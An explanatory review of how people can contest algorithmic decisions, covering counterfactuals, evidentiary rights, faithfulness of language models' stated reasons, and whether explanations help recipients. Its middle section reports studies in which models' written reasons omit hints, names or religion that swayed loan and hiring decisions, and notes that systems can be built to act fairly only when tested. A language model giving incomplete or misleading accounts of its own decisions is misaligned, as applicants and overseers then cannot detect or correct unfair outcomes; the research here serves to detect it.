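A decision can also be right given the data the model used but wrong once other facts are considered. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating. If a professor made the accusation, the student could produce early drafts, handwritten notes or a version history to show that she wrote the work, and the professor would take them into account. An automated detector that uses only the submitted answers cannot consider this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence" when they would change the correct decision.

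They base this on the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should form their beliefs using all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that decisions based on more features are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on fewer, provided the model makes the best possible use of the features in each case. The proof counts all errors equally, which suits an institution with a threshold of 50 per cent but not one with a stricter threshold.

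Suppose a lender requires more than a 90 per cent chance of repayment, and 300 applicants each have a 95 per cent chance. It approves them all, and 15 default. New evidence then shows that 200 of them are certain to repay and the other 100 each have an 85 per cent chance. The lender now refuses those 100, although 85 would have repaid, so its errors rise from 15 to 85. It still benefits, because its 90 per cent threshold means that it in effect treats a default as nine times as costly as refusing someone who would have repaid. New evidence should therefore improve the lender's decisions by its own standards, even though it may increase the number of errors.

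New facts are difficult to use in practice because no model exists for each one a person might bring. If the loan applicant explains that she left her last job after nine years to nurse a parent, the lender cannot enter this into its formula. She has to persuade someone that it makes her more likely to repay than the two years in her current job suggest. The lender also has to allow for people mentioning only what helps them. Freiesleben and colleagues expect a negotiation, and think the institution should be most open to it when its model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is uncertain.

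The student is in a stronger position than the borrower because she is accused of something in the past, and a full version history could come close to proving that she did not cheat. No document can prove that someone will repay a loan, and some people who look certain to default will repay it after an unexpected event such as a lottery win.

### What counterfactuals can still reveal

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside complaints of discrimination, where counterfactuals are most useful. Huang and Grote imagine a job candidate, Kenji, who would not have been rejected if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The employer might regard the first as the smaller change and report only that. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may still use the second to contest the decision, because an employer should not make his chances depend on his race. He can do so even if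 the model predicted his performance correctly.

The counterfactuals that best help people contest a decision therefore often do not help them plan. Kenji can gain experience but cannot change his race, so a single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both purposes.

A counterfactual is sometimes only part of what a person needs to contest a decision. Kyle Behm's personality test results kept him out of service jobs. The relevant counterfactual would have been that he would have got an interview with a better result. He would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused the poor result and did not affect his work. His record in previous jobs could help him show this, but another applicant with the same test result might have no such record.

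Counterfactuals can also show that a generally sound pattern does not apply to someone. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual that the model would not have given him this rating if he weren't vegan. The pattern makes sense, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95 per cent of people, he has good reason to think he is in the other 5 per cent. The counterfactual shows him which further fact about himself matters, but he can use it only if he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition.

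Discrimination is harder to find when it depends on a combination of traits. Suppose a hiring model requires 30 points for an interview and gives a Black woman 22. It would give 27 to an otherwise identical white woman or Black man, and 32 to a white man. If she asks whether she would have got an interview if she were white, or if she were a man, the answer is no each time. She would discover that a white man with her qualifications would have got one only by asking about both changes together.

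Ruling out such effects completely requires testing every combination. With *n* traits that each have one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which means 3 for two traits, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Testing the full set soon takes a lot of work, even though each counterfactual takes little.

### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people submit a limited number of altered applications of their choice to the model to see whether the decision changes. They could then test their own suspicions, and the institution would have less opportunity to select explanations that suit it.

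Many people would not know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but might not have realised that it mattered to a personality test. Huang and Grote compare him to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his own habits but needs a doctor to ask about the relevant ones. They propose case workers who know the law, the model and earlier complaints, and who could help people decide how to use their queries. A person could test the most plausible suspicion first or spread the queries across different kinds of features.

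Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a set of "evidentiary rights" based on a similar idea. People could verify their data, compare their treatment with similar cases and test the model with altered inputs. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the model version used in her case, and could make up to 50 queries. She would see scores and rankings but not the model's inner workings. If the organisation had not kept that version, the missing evidence would count against it.

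Stewart gives the invented example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The difference would give her grounds to appeal, but the decision wouldn't be reversed automatically. The employer would have to explain why the year is relevant to the job, and she would get relief if it couldn't. Some tests would leave more room for argument because an employer might, for example, reasonably treat "25 years of experience" differently from "extensive experience".

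People also need a way to use evidence to get a decision changed. Stewart points out that contestation can fail because there is nowhere to appeal, because the reviewers follow no clear standards, or because a successful challenge changes nothing. Catherine Taylor knew that her background report was wrong, but one company had a policy of not changing its records.

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they did not. How well the organisation had explained its decision made almost no difference to the outcome.

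These figures are weak evidence that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers may avoid cases they cannot prove, and judges may grant access to people whose cases already look strong. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and the number of finished cases without access is 11 in one count and 13 in another. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access when people could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access when their claims were general. A person with specific claims probably has a stronger case anyway, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. The survey does show that access is not enough by itself. In all six cases about platforms' liability, people examined the algorithms in full and still lost, because American law shields platforms from such claims.

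### Cost, gaming and privacy

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that institutions may find all this expensive, but reply that a right to contest may mean little without such evidence, and that an institution that cannot afford to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. The costs also differ a great deal. Showing the applicant three figures costs the lender almost nothing. Training ten models costs more, but the lender can use the same ten for every applicant. Considering new facts takes staff time in each case. A lender could therefore object to long negotiations, but that would not excuse hiding the applicant's debt ratio from her.

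It is hard to predict how many people would use these rights. Stewart notes that Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit reports, or about 4 for every 100 people who use credit, and expects similar numbers for these rights. More people might use a test that gives immediate answers, especially just after a refusal.

People might also learn to manipulate the system. Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people would be best placed to do so, which could deepen inequality. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a complex model, and that testers have checked American landlords for discrimination since 1968 without the abuse critics might fear. The first reply does not hold for simple models, since an applicant who knew the lender used a weighted sum could recover its formula with three queries. But she could use the formula only by earning more, borrowing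 less, staying in her job or lying about figures the lender can check. Manipulation is a greater danger when rewording a CV is enough, or when the system is meant to catch fraud. For fraud detection, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives.

Institutions could also cheat by programming their systems to recognise test queries and answer them fairly while still discriminating against real applicants. A similar method can fool LIME and SHAP. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections and penalties.

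Queries can also expose private information, because someone who collects enough answers may be able to reconstruct the model or infer facts about the people in its data. Privacy protections therefore limit the number of queries, although each extra query improves a person's chances of finding something. Stewart's 50 queries would cover all 31 combinations of five traits, but not all 63 combinations of six.

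### Who has to find the mistake

These proposals leave most of the work to the person with the least information. She has just lost a loan or a job, and now has to suspect a particular fault, test for it and argue her case. Huang and Grote defend this effort because the alternatives sceptics prefer, such as audits and expert approval, give individuals no role. Stewart would reduce it by having organisations run a standard set of tests on request and report the results in plain language, with publicly funded testers for difficult cases. Trained staff usually carry out housing tests too, so many people would probably still depend on professionals.

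The lender could check its decisions for many problems without waiting for a complaint. It could ask every applicant to confirm her figures, test refusals for dependence on protected traits, and send anyone on whom its models disagree to a loan officer. The applicant cannot measure this disagreement, called predictive multiplicity, herself because only the lender can train the other models. If the lender did this, she would have to supply only what it could not know, such as why she left her last job.

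### When the institution's goal is the problem

Freiesleben and colleagues describe evidence that an institution has failed by its own standards, but that evidence cannot help someone who objects to those standards. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh distinguish bias that misrepresents the world from data that accurately reflects an unjust world. They imagine a bank that marks an applicant down partly because she has no mortgage. Having a mortgage may be a reasonable sign of financial reliability, but past discrimination has left women with less property than men, so even an accurate prediction passes that disadvantage on.

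They also describe an algorithm that the Austrian public employment service designed to predict whether job seekers would find work. It lowered the predicted chances of women, people with caring responsibilities and people from outside the European Union. The service planned to give no support to people with a chance below 25 per cent, because it considered them unlikely to succeed, or to people at 66 per cent or above, because it expected them to manage alone. A woman with an accurate prediction of 20 per cent could check her file, compare ten models and submit every relevant fact without finding an error. She would object that the service should help people with poor prospects, and to get that help she would have to change its policy.

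People may also disagree about what an institution's goal is. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied wanted its care programme to reach patients with serious medical needs, but its software predicted spending. A patient just below the cut-off can contest the decision effectively only if the hospital has to say what the programme is for and accept challenges on that basis. She could then ask for a place and present her medical records as evidence to overrule the software. If the hospital only had to defend the software's prediction, her illnesses would matter only so far as they predict high spending.

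## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Someone who contests a decision usually starts with the reason the institution gave. Language models increasingly write these reasons, and sometimes the same model also makes the decision. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that recruitment platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed already use language models to assess candidates. LIME and SHAP present their results as numbers, but a language model writes a fluent paragraph that could have come from a recruiter or loan officer, so readers may assume the paragraph describes what led to the decision.

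### How a language model produces its reasons

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It writes by adding a likely one and repeating the process with the longer text. Developers train the network on an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust it to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly.

Suppose a lender gives a language model an applicant's file and asks for a decision and a reason. The model writes "refuse" and then "because her debt is too high for her income". It produces both the same way, by continuing the text. The reason will probably be sensible, since people often mention debt when they write about refused loans. But no step in the process checks the reason against the calculations that produced "refuse".

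Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes in this text when it produces the answer, so the reasoning can affect the decision, but it can also leave out something else that did. If a name in an application makes the model more likely to call a debt ratio of 0.40 "manageable", the reasoning may lead to an approval without mentioning the name.

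*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not. An incomplete explanation might hide discrimination from a refused applicant, and an unsound one might lead her to fix something that did not affect the decision.

### Changing one fact and checking the reasons

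Researchers usually test for omissions by changing one fact in the input, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention that fact. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, define the test precisely. They give the model two versions of each file and look at the files where the decisions differ. A factor is an "unverbalized bias" if it meets two conditions:

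- the changes favour one version over the other by more than chance would explain
- the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30 per cent of the files where the decision changed

Suppose the lender runs 1,000 files through its model, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The model approves 40 applicants only under the woman's name and 15 only under the man's, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If the name made no difference, the 55 changed decisions would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 15 would happen only about one time in a thousand. The lender then reads the model's reasoning in those 55 cases. If the reasoning cites gender in only five of them, the model has an unverbalized bias.

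"Bias" here means a consistent shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. The test can detect only the factors that someone thinks to try. A language model can also give different answers to the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a single changed decision proves little.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

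The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. The rate was lowest when the hint was a supposed earlier answer (35.5 per cent) or a professor's opinion (53.9 per cent). Loan and job files can contain similar material, such as a note that the lender has refused the applicant before. Young did not test such files, but his results give a reason to check whether such notes affect decisions without appearing in the stated reasons.

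Reasoning models typically produce a long passage of working and then a shorter answer for the user. Young searched both for keywords related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the working passages but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young describes this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select an answer, so there was little need to repeat the working in the final text. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final text may miss an influence that the lender could find in its own records.

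The percentages depend heavily on the method. When the same cases were classified a second way, the overall rate was 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. Young followed the design of a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the reasoning disclosed influential hints only 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, perhaps partly because his hints were more explicit. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions even without planted hints.

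### Race, gender and religion in simulated decisions

Karvonen and Marks had models screen real résumés with names that signalled different races and genders. In a simple scenario, instructions not to discriminate kept the differences in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

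The researchers searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a significant gap. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never acknowledged either factor. Removing names would not fully eliminate the bias, because some models also favoured résumés that mentioned a historically Black college over similar ones that mentioned a mostly white college.

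Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for factors that affect a language model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasons. One model suggested what to test, and software compared decisions by seven others on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

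The search also found factors that a standard discrimination audit might miss. Google's Gemma 3 models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 percentage points more often than informal ones, without giving tone as a reason. If an applicant was refused a loan because of her writing style but the refusal letter mentioned only her debts, she would not know to dispute the real reason.

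All the gender effects that met the researchers' conditions favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minorities, so a rejected white man would also have reason to ask for such a test. Effects of 3 to 5 percentage points leave most individual decisions unchanged, but they would alter tens of thousands if companies used the models widely. The researchers checked their method by giving a model secret instructions to be biased, and the method detected 85 per cent of those biases.

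A model's reasoning can mention race or gender and dismiss it as irrelevant even though it affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic factors far more often than the other models, sometimes calling them irrelevant to the loan. Their test treats a factor dismissed in the reasoning as verbalized, even if it affected the decision.

All the models in these two experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the pattern may not hold for newer ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how 13 models treated male and female candidates. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 percentage points and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer GPT-5.4-mini showed no measurable gap. However, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women by 2.9 points in one of their hiring tests. Employers therefore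 can't rely on someone else's test that found no gap, and have to test the model with their own instructions and job descriptions.

### Asking a model what would have changed its decision

An applicant might ask the model what would have got her the loan. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested answers to questions like this. Seven models made simple predictions, such as whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million given its size and number of rooms. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of features, so they knew exactly where its prediction changed. They then asked each model to alter the input enough to reverse its prediction.

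The models usually proposed a change that worked but was far larger than necessary, unless the researchers asked for the smallest one. To get a house over the price limit, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms, 46 per cent of the time. When the researchers did ask for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small to work. For predictions about income, the average share of answers that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

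The loan applicant needs an income of 46 if nothing else changes. The first kind of answer is like telling her that 200 would be enough, which is true but useless. The second is like telling her that 42 would be enough, but with 42 she would score 26 and be refused again.

The researchers suggest that models are bad at this because the usual training doesn't reward them for predicting their own outputs in a separate conversation. When they told one model to predict its own decisions as it went, the share of successful answers rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. The lender can change the file and run the model again instead of relying on such predictions.

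### Correct reasons that leave people refused

Sometimes fixed rules make the decision and the language model only writes the letter explaining it. The letter can then be compared with the full set of true reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for American public housing. The rules exclude families with net assets over $100,000 and families who own a suitable home, and both rules apply to this family. Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were too high but did not mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again.

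Arunkumar therefore tests whether some change to the facts in the explanation could reverse the decision. If several reasons are each enough for a refusal, the explanation has to cite at least one fact from each. For instance, if the family also had a disqualifying record, a letter that mentioned only its assets and home would fail the test. In six of the seven sets of rules he examined, naming one correct reason was almost never enough when two or more applied.

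In one study, 20 models explained refusals, most of which involved several reasons. For refusals with several reasons, explanations from smaller open models passed the test 23 to 70 per cent of the time, while those from the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92 to 99 per cent. The strongest models' average fell to 84 per cent when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

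Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal which explanations were useless. Arunkumar measured how often each check would rank a useful explanation above a useless one, where chance would score 0.5. Checking whether the explanation named a real reason scored 0.49, and asking a language model to judge whether the reasons were correct did little better. But when he asked GPT-6 Luna whether acting on the explanation would work, its ratings scored 0.97.

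Passing the test means only that some change to the cited facts would change the decision. When Arunkumar asked 13 mostly small models to write to the applicants, following the models' advice exactly led to approval in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Asking for every reason improved the explanations of most open models. Having software compute all the reasons from the rules and the language model put them into words worked even better. With this method, three small models passed the original test 95 per cent of the time on average.

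The applications were invented, and another language model extracted the reasons from most of the letters, so the figures don't measure how often real applicants get bad advice. In many of the simulated refusals, nothing the applicant could change would have helped. Arunkumar didn't measure whether the models told people this.

A language model may also have to describe another model's decision. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined letters that language models wrote from SHAP results. The letters rarely mentioned characteristics such as gender. Excluding one dataset, 45 of the 46 mentions were assurances that the predictive model had not used them. Such an assurance deserves weight only if someone has tested the predictive model, because it is possible to build a discriminatory model whose SHAP values don't reveal the discrimination.

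### Evidence that the reasons are informative

Stated reasons can omit something and still tell people a good deal. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected decisions and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The decisions concerned matters such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave. Five other models then predicted each model's answers to slightly different cases, with and without its explanation. The researchers scored the improvement like this:

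gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 80 per cent of the lender's decisions without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider could not supply.

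But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving it into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

This research is compatible with the hiring experiments. A lender's model might base nearly all its decisions on income and debt and cite those factors in its explanations, which would help observers predict its behaviour. It could still favour one religion in 4 cases out of 100 without mentioning it. This bias would barely affect the accuracy of observers' predictions, but it would matter a great deal to the people it affected. Karvonen and Marks also suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems that the model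 has to solve step by step than in résumé screening, where it can easily produce a plausible reason for either decision.

Training can probably help models state their real reasons. In Young's tests, a model's family and training method predicted how often it disclosed hints better than its size did, and a newer DeepSeek model disclosed them more often than DeepSeek-R1. Young also cites a method that narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning by training models to reason consistently. But general training in reasoning may not be enough. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unstated biases in the loan decisions of a reasoning model and a related model without that training.

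*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* proposes changing the decision instead. The method deletes the factors that the model did not cite as reasons and has it decide again. If the lender's model cited only income and debt, for example, it would have to reconsider the file without the applicant's name or years in her job. Peters argued that an explanation program, unlike a person, does not hold the decision-maker to the reasons it gives, and this method partly does so. But the deletions might remove relevant information, and the model could still infer some of the deleted facts from those that remain.

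### Reading the model's internal representations

Researchers can also look for an influence inside the network. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers for texts about one group and for texts about another. The difference between the averages gave them a direction that corresponded roughly to race or gender. They then adjusted each new list **v** like this:

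**v′** = **v** − (**v**·**u** − b) **u**

Here **u** is the direction, **v**·**u** measures how far the list points along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 5 and the other 1, the adjustment sets everyone to 3 and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. Across the open models tested, this reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when a college name suggested the candidate's race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

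*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used related methods to study other traits. Strengthening a model's representation of a candidate as adaptable or collaborative significantly changed how likely the model was to hire the candidate. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender.

These methods are much more useful to a researcher than to a rejected candidate. They require access to the network's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models seldom give, and someone must choose which concepts to look for. A list of numbers would not help the candidate understand her rejection either. But an employer or auditor could neutralise race in the model and run her application again. If the decision then changed to an interview, she would have evidence that the model's stated reason was incomplete, without needing to understand the method.

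### When a stated reason is good enough for an appeal

An institution can first check the model's stated reason against the file. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles of people and films and say what the rejected ones lacked. In about 32 per cent of the rejections that named something specific, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. If a model rejects a job candidate for having no management experience, someone should check whether her CV mentions any.

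The next step is to change what the reason cites and run the model again. Rastogi added the missing fact to the rejected profile and, in a separate test, added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one set of tests, the fact changed the model's choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but a second set with different models did not confirm this. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the profile that the model had criticised than in one it had not mentioned. Editing a profile can therefore change the choice even when the added text is irrelevant, so the test needs an irrelevant edit for comparison.

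Suppose the lender's language model says that it refused the applicant because of her debt ratio. The lender could run an unchanged copy of the model ten times on each of four versions of her file, with results like these:

| Version of the file | Refusals in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Original, with a debt ratio of 0.40 | 10 |
| Debt ratio changed to 0.25 | 1 |
| Irrelevant sentence added about her debts | 10 |
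| Man's name instead of hers | 10 |

These invented results would be good evidence that her debt mattered. The 40 runs would also fit within the 50 queries that Stewart would allow anyone contesting a decision. If the lower ratio still led to nine refusals, the stated reason would be either false or only one of several, as it was for the family with the house. The lender would have to find the others and show that changing all of them together reversed the decision.

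The last row is weaker evidence. An effect of 3 or 4 percentage points changes so few decisions that tests on one person's file will usually miss it, so ten identical refusals under a man's name should not count as proof that the model treats women fairly. The lender should therefore also have to produce a recent test of its model on thousands of paired files, covering protected characteristics and factors such as writing style, because the applicant could not carry out that test herself.

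Even if the reason passes these tests, the refusal may be a mistake, and the applicant can still contest it. If the reason fails, the lender shouldn't be allowed to rely on it in the appeal or ask the model for a better one. Someone should decide the application again and give reasons that the lender can support from the file.

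## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Suppose the lender tests its stated reason and finds that the recorded debt ratio really did lead to the refusal. The applicant might read the letter, feel that the lender had treated her properly, and never notice that the ratio was wrong. An explanation can help a person in at least four ways, and succeeding at one does not guarantee the others:

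| Outcome | What researchers can measure | The loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ratings of satisfaction, trust or fairness | She says the letter was clear |
| Understanding the system | Answers to new cases | She can tell how the lender would score a friend |
| Spotting a wrong decision | Objections to wrong decisions, compared with objections to correct ones | She notices that 0.40 should be 0.25 |
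| Getting the decision changed | Reversals | The lender corrects her file and approves the loan |

Researchers can measure the first outcome with a questionnaire, and many studies measure only that. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evidence on AI in the justice system, reports that evaluations often cover efficiency and task performance but neglect comprehension, fairness and people's experience. Many experiments also study professionals who use a system's advice, such as doctors or recruiters. Decision subjects are in a different position because the system has judged them and they usually see only their own case.

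### What people want explanations for

In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) describe workshops they held in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed imagined systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law. They wanted explanations to find errors, appeal, do better next time and expose discrimination. Some saw an explanation as a sign of respect, and a few said they were the kind of person who needs to know.

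Participants did not always put explanations first. One American participant expected not to understand some explanations, however careful, and preferred the most accurate credit system as long as it allowed appeals. Others saw no need to explain a parking fine when a photograph showed the car. Participants also valued negotiability, Woodruff and colleagues' term for the chance to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. An applicant who left her last job to nurse a parent may want the lender to make an exception more than she wants its rule explained.

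With 60 people, the workshops reveal a range of wishes but not how common each one is. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured the strength of such preferences among 1,919 American job seekers. Each participant made eight choices between two hypothetical hiring systems whose features varied at random. The researchers then calculated how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system:

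| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

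The value participants placed on explanations and appeals hardly changed as the system's error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent. If people wanted explanations mainly to catch mistakes, one might expect them to value explanations more when a system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value procedures partly for the respect they express. This would fit the view that people need reasons to make sense of what happens to them, but participants may also have doubted that appeals work when a system often errs. Participants read the words "meaningful explanation" but never saw one, so the experiment measures how much people want explanations, not how much explanations help them.

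### Explanations that say nothing

People can want an explanation and be satisfied with an empty one. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best ages for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the American public pension. Participants practised on ten problems and saw the right answers, a third with no explanation, a third with an empty one and a third with an informative one. They then solved ten new problems without help.

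For someone who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was only that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. The informative one added that waiting was worthwhile because the person would live a long time and would get larger monthly payments. In the test, people who had read informative explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty ones and 2.87 years for those given none. The type of explanation accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's errors, a modest effect. Informative explanations had a clear advantage over no explanation only in the bonuses people earned for accuracy, not in their average error.

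Both groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the software, and satisfaction was almost unrelated to test performance (its correlation with errors was −0.07). The participants were learning a rule and had only a small bonus at stake, so a refused borrower might read an explanation more critically. Still, the result suggests that whether applicants like a lender's letters may be a poor measure of whether the letters help them.

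*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged how large a model's error was. All participants saw the data and SHAP values, and some also read an explanation written by a language model, either for that prediction or for a different one. Participants were right 45.0 per cent of the time without a written explanation, 47.9 per cent with the right one and 45.8 per cent with the wrong one, differences small enough to be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 without a written explanation to 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, although the second increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

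### Trust and the intention to appeal

In 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported a study in which 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The press release, UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

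| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are large shifts for a short text, but smaller than the headline suggests. The middle of a seven-point scale is 4, so people who got an explanation were close to neutral about the reliability of the process, and on average still leaned towards appealing. The press release gives no measure of how widely answers varied, so readers can't tell from it how large the effects are compared with the ordinary differences between people.

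The participants only imagined losing a case, so they had no lawyer to pay or deadline to meet, and people who intend to appeal may not do so. They also lacked a real litigant's knowledge of the events. A tenant who paid her rent can tell that a ruling about unpaid rent is wrong, but someone imagining the ruling has nothing to compare it with.

A drop in people's intention to appeal could therefore mean that the explanation helped them see that the ruling was sound, or that it pacified them, making them less likely to object whether or not they had good grounds. One of the American workshop participants raised the first possibility, pointing out that an explanation might make you realise you have no reason to appeal. The press release mentions no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings, and without one the experiment cannot distinguish warranted trust from pacification.

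Other studies of people's perceptions have the same limitation. Chuan, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, found that explaining an AI loan-approval system with a decision tree made the process and the information provided seem more just to people who were affected by the system without choosing to be. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer and her co-authors found that a favourable outcome predicted perceived fairness, trust and acceptance better than any other single factor. If a lender asked all its applicants to rate its fairness, the ratings would therefore partly reflect how many it had approved.

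Feeling in control can also do harm. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) cites research by Brandimarte and colleagues in which people with more control over their personal data became overconfident and ended up worse off than people with little control. An applicant who feels well informed might similarly stop checking her file.

### An experiment that could tell trust from pacification

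Researchers could separate the two by explaining both correct and incorrect decisions and comparing how often people appeal. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 40 per cent of each group appeal when they get no explanation. It then tries two different letters on similar groups of 1,000, with these invented results:

| Appeals | No explanation | Letter that informs | Letter that pacifies |
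|---|---|---|---|
| From 900 people correctly refused | 360 | 225 | 225 |
| From 100 people wrongly refused | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| Total | 400 | 285 | 250 |

Both letters reduce the total by more than a quarter, so a lender that counted only appeals would think both had worked. But the informative letter leads 20 more of the wrongly refused people to appeal, while the pacifying letter leads 15 of them to give up. A simple measure shows the difference:

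discernment = appeal rate for wrong decisions − appeal rate for correct decisions

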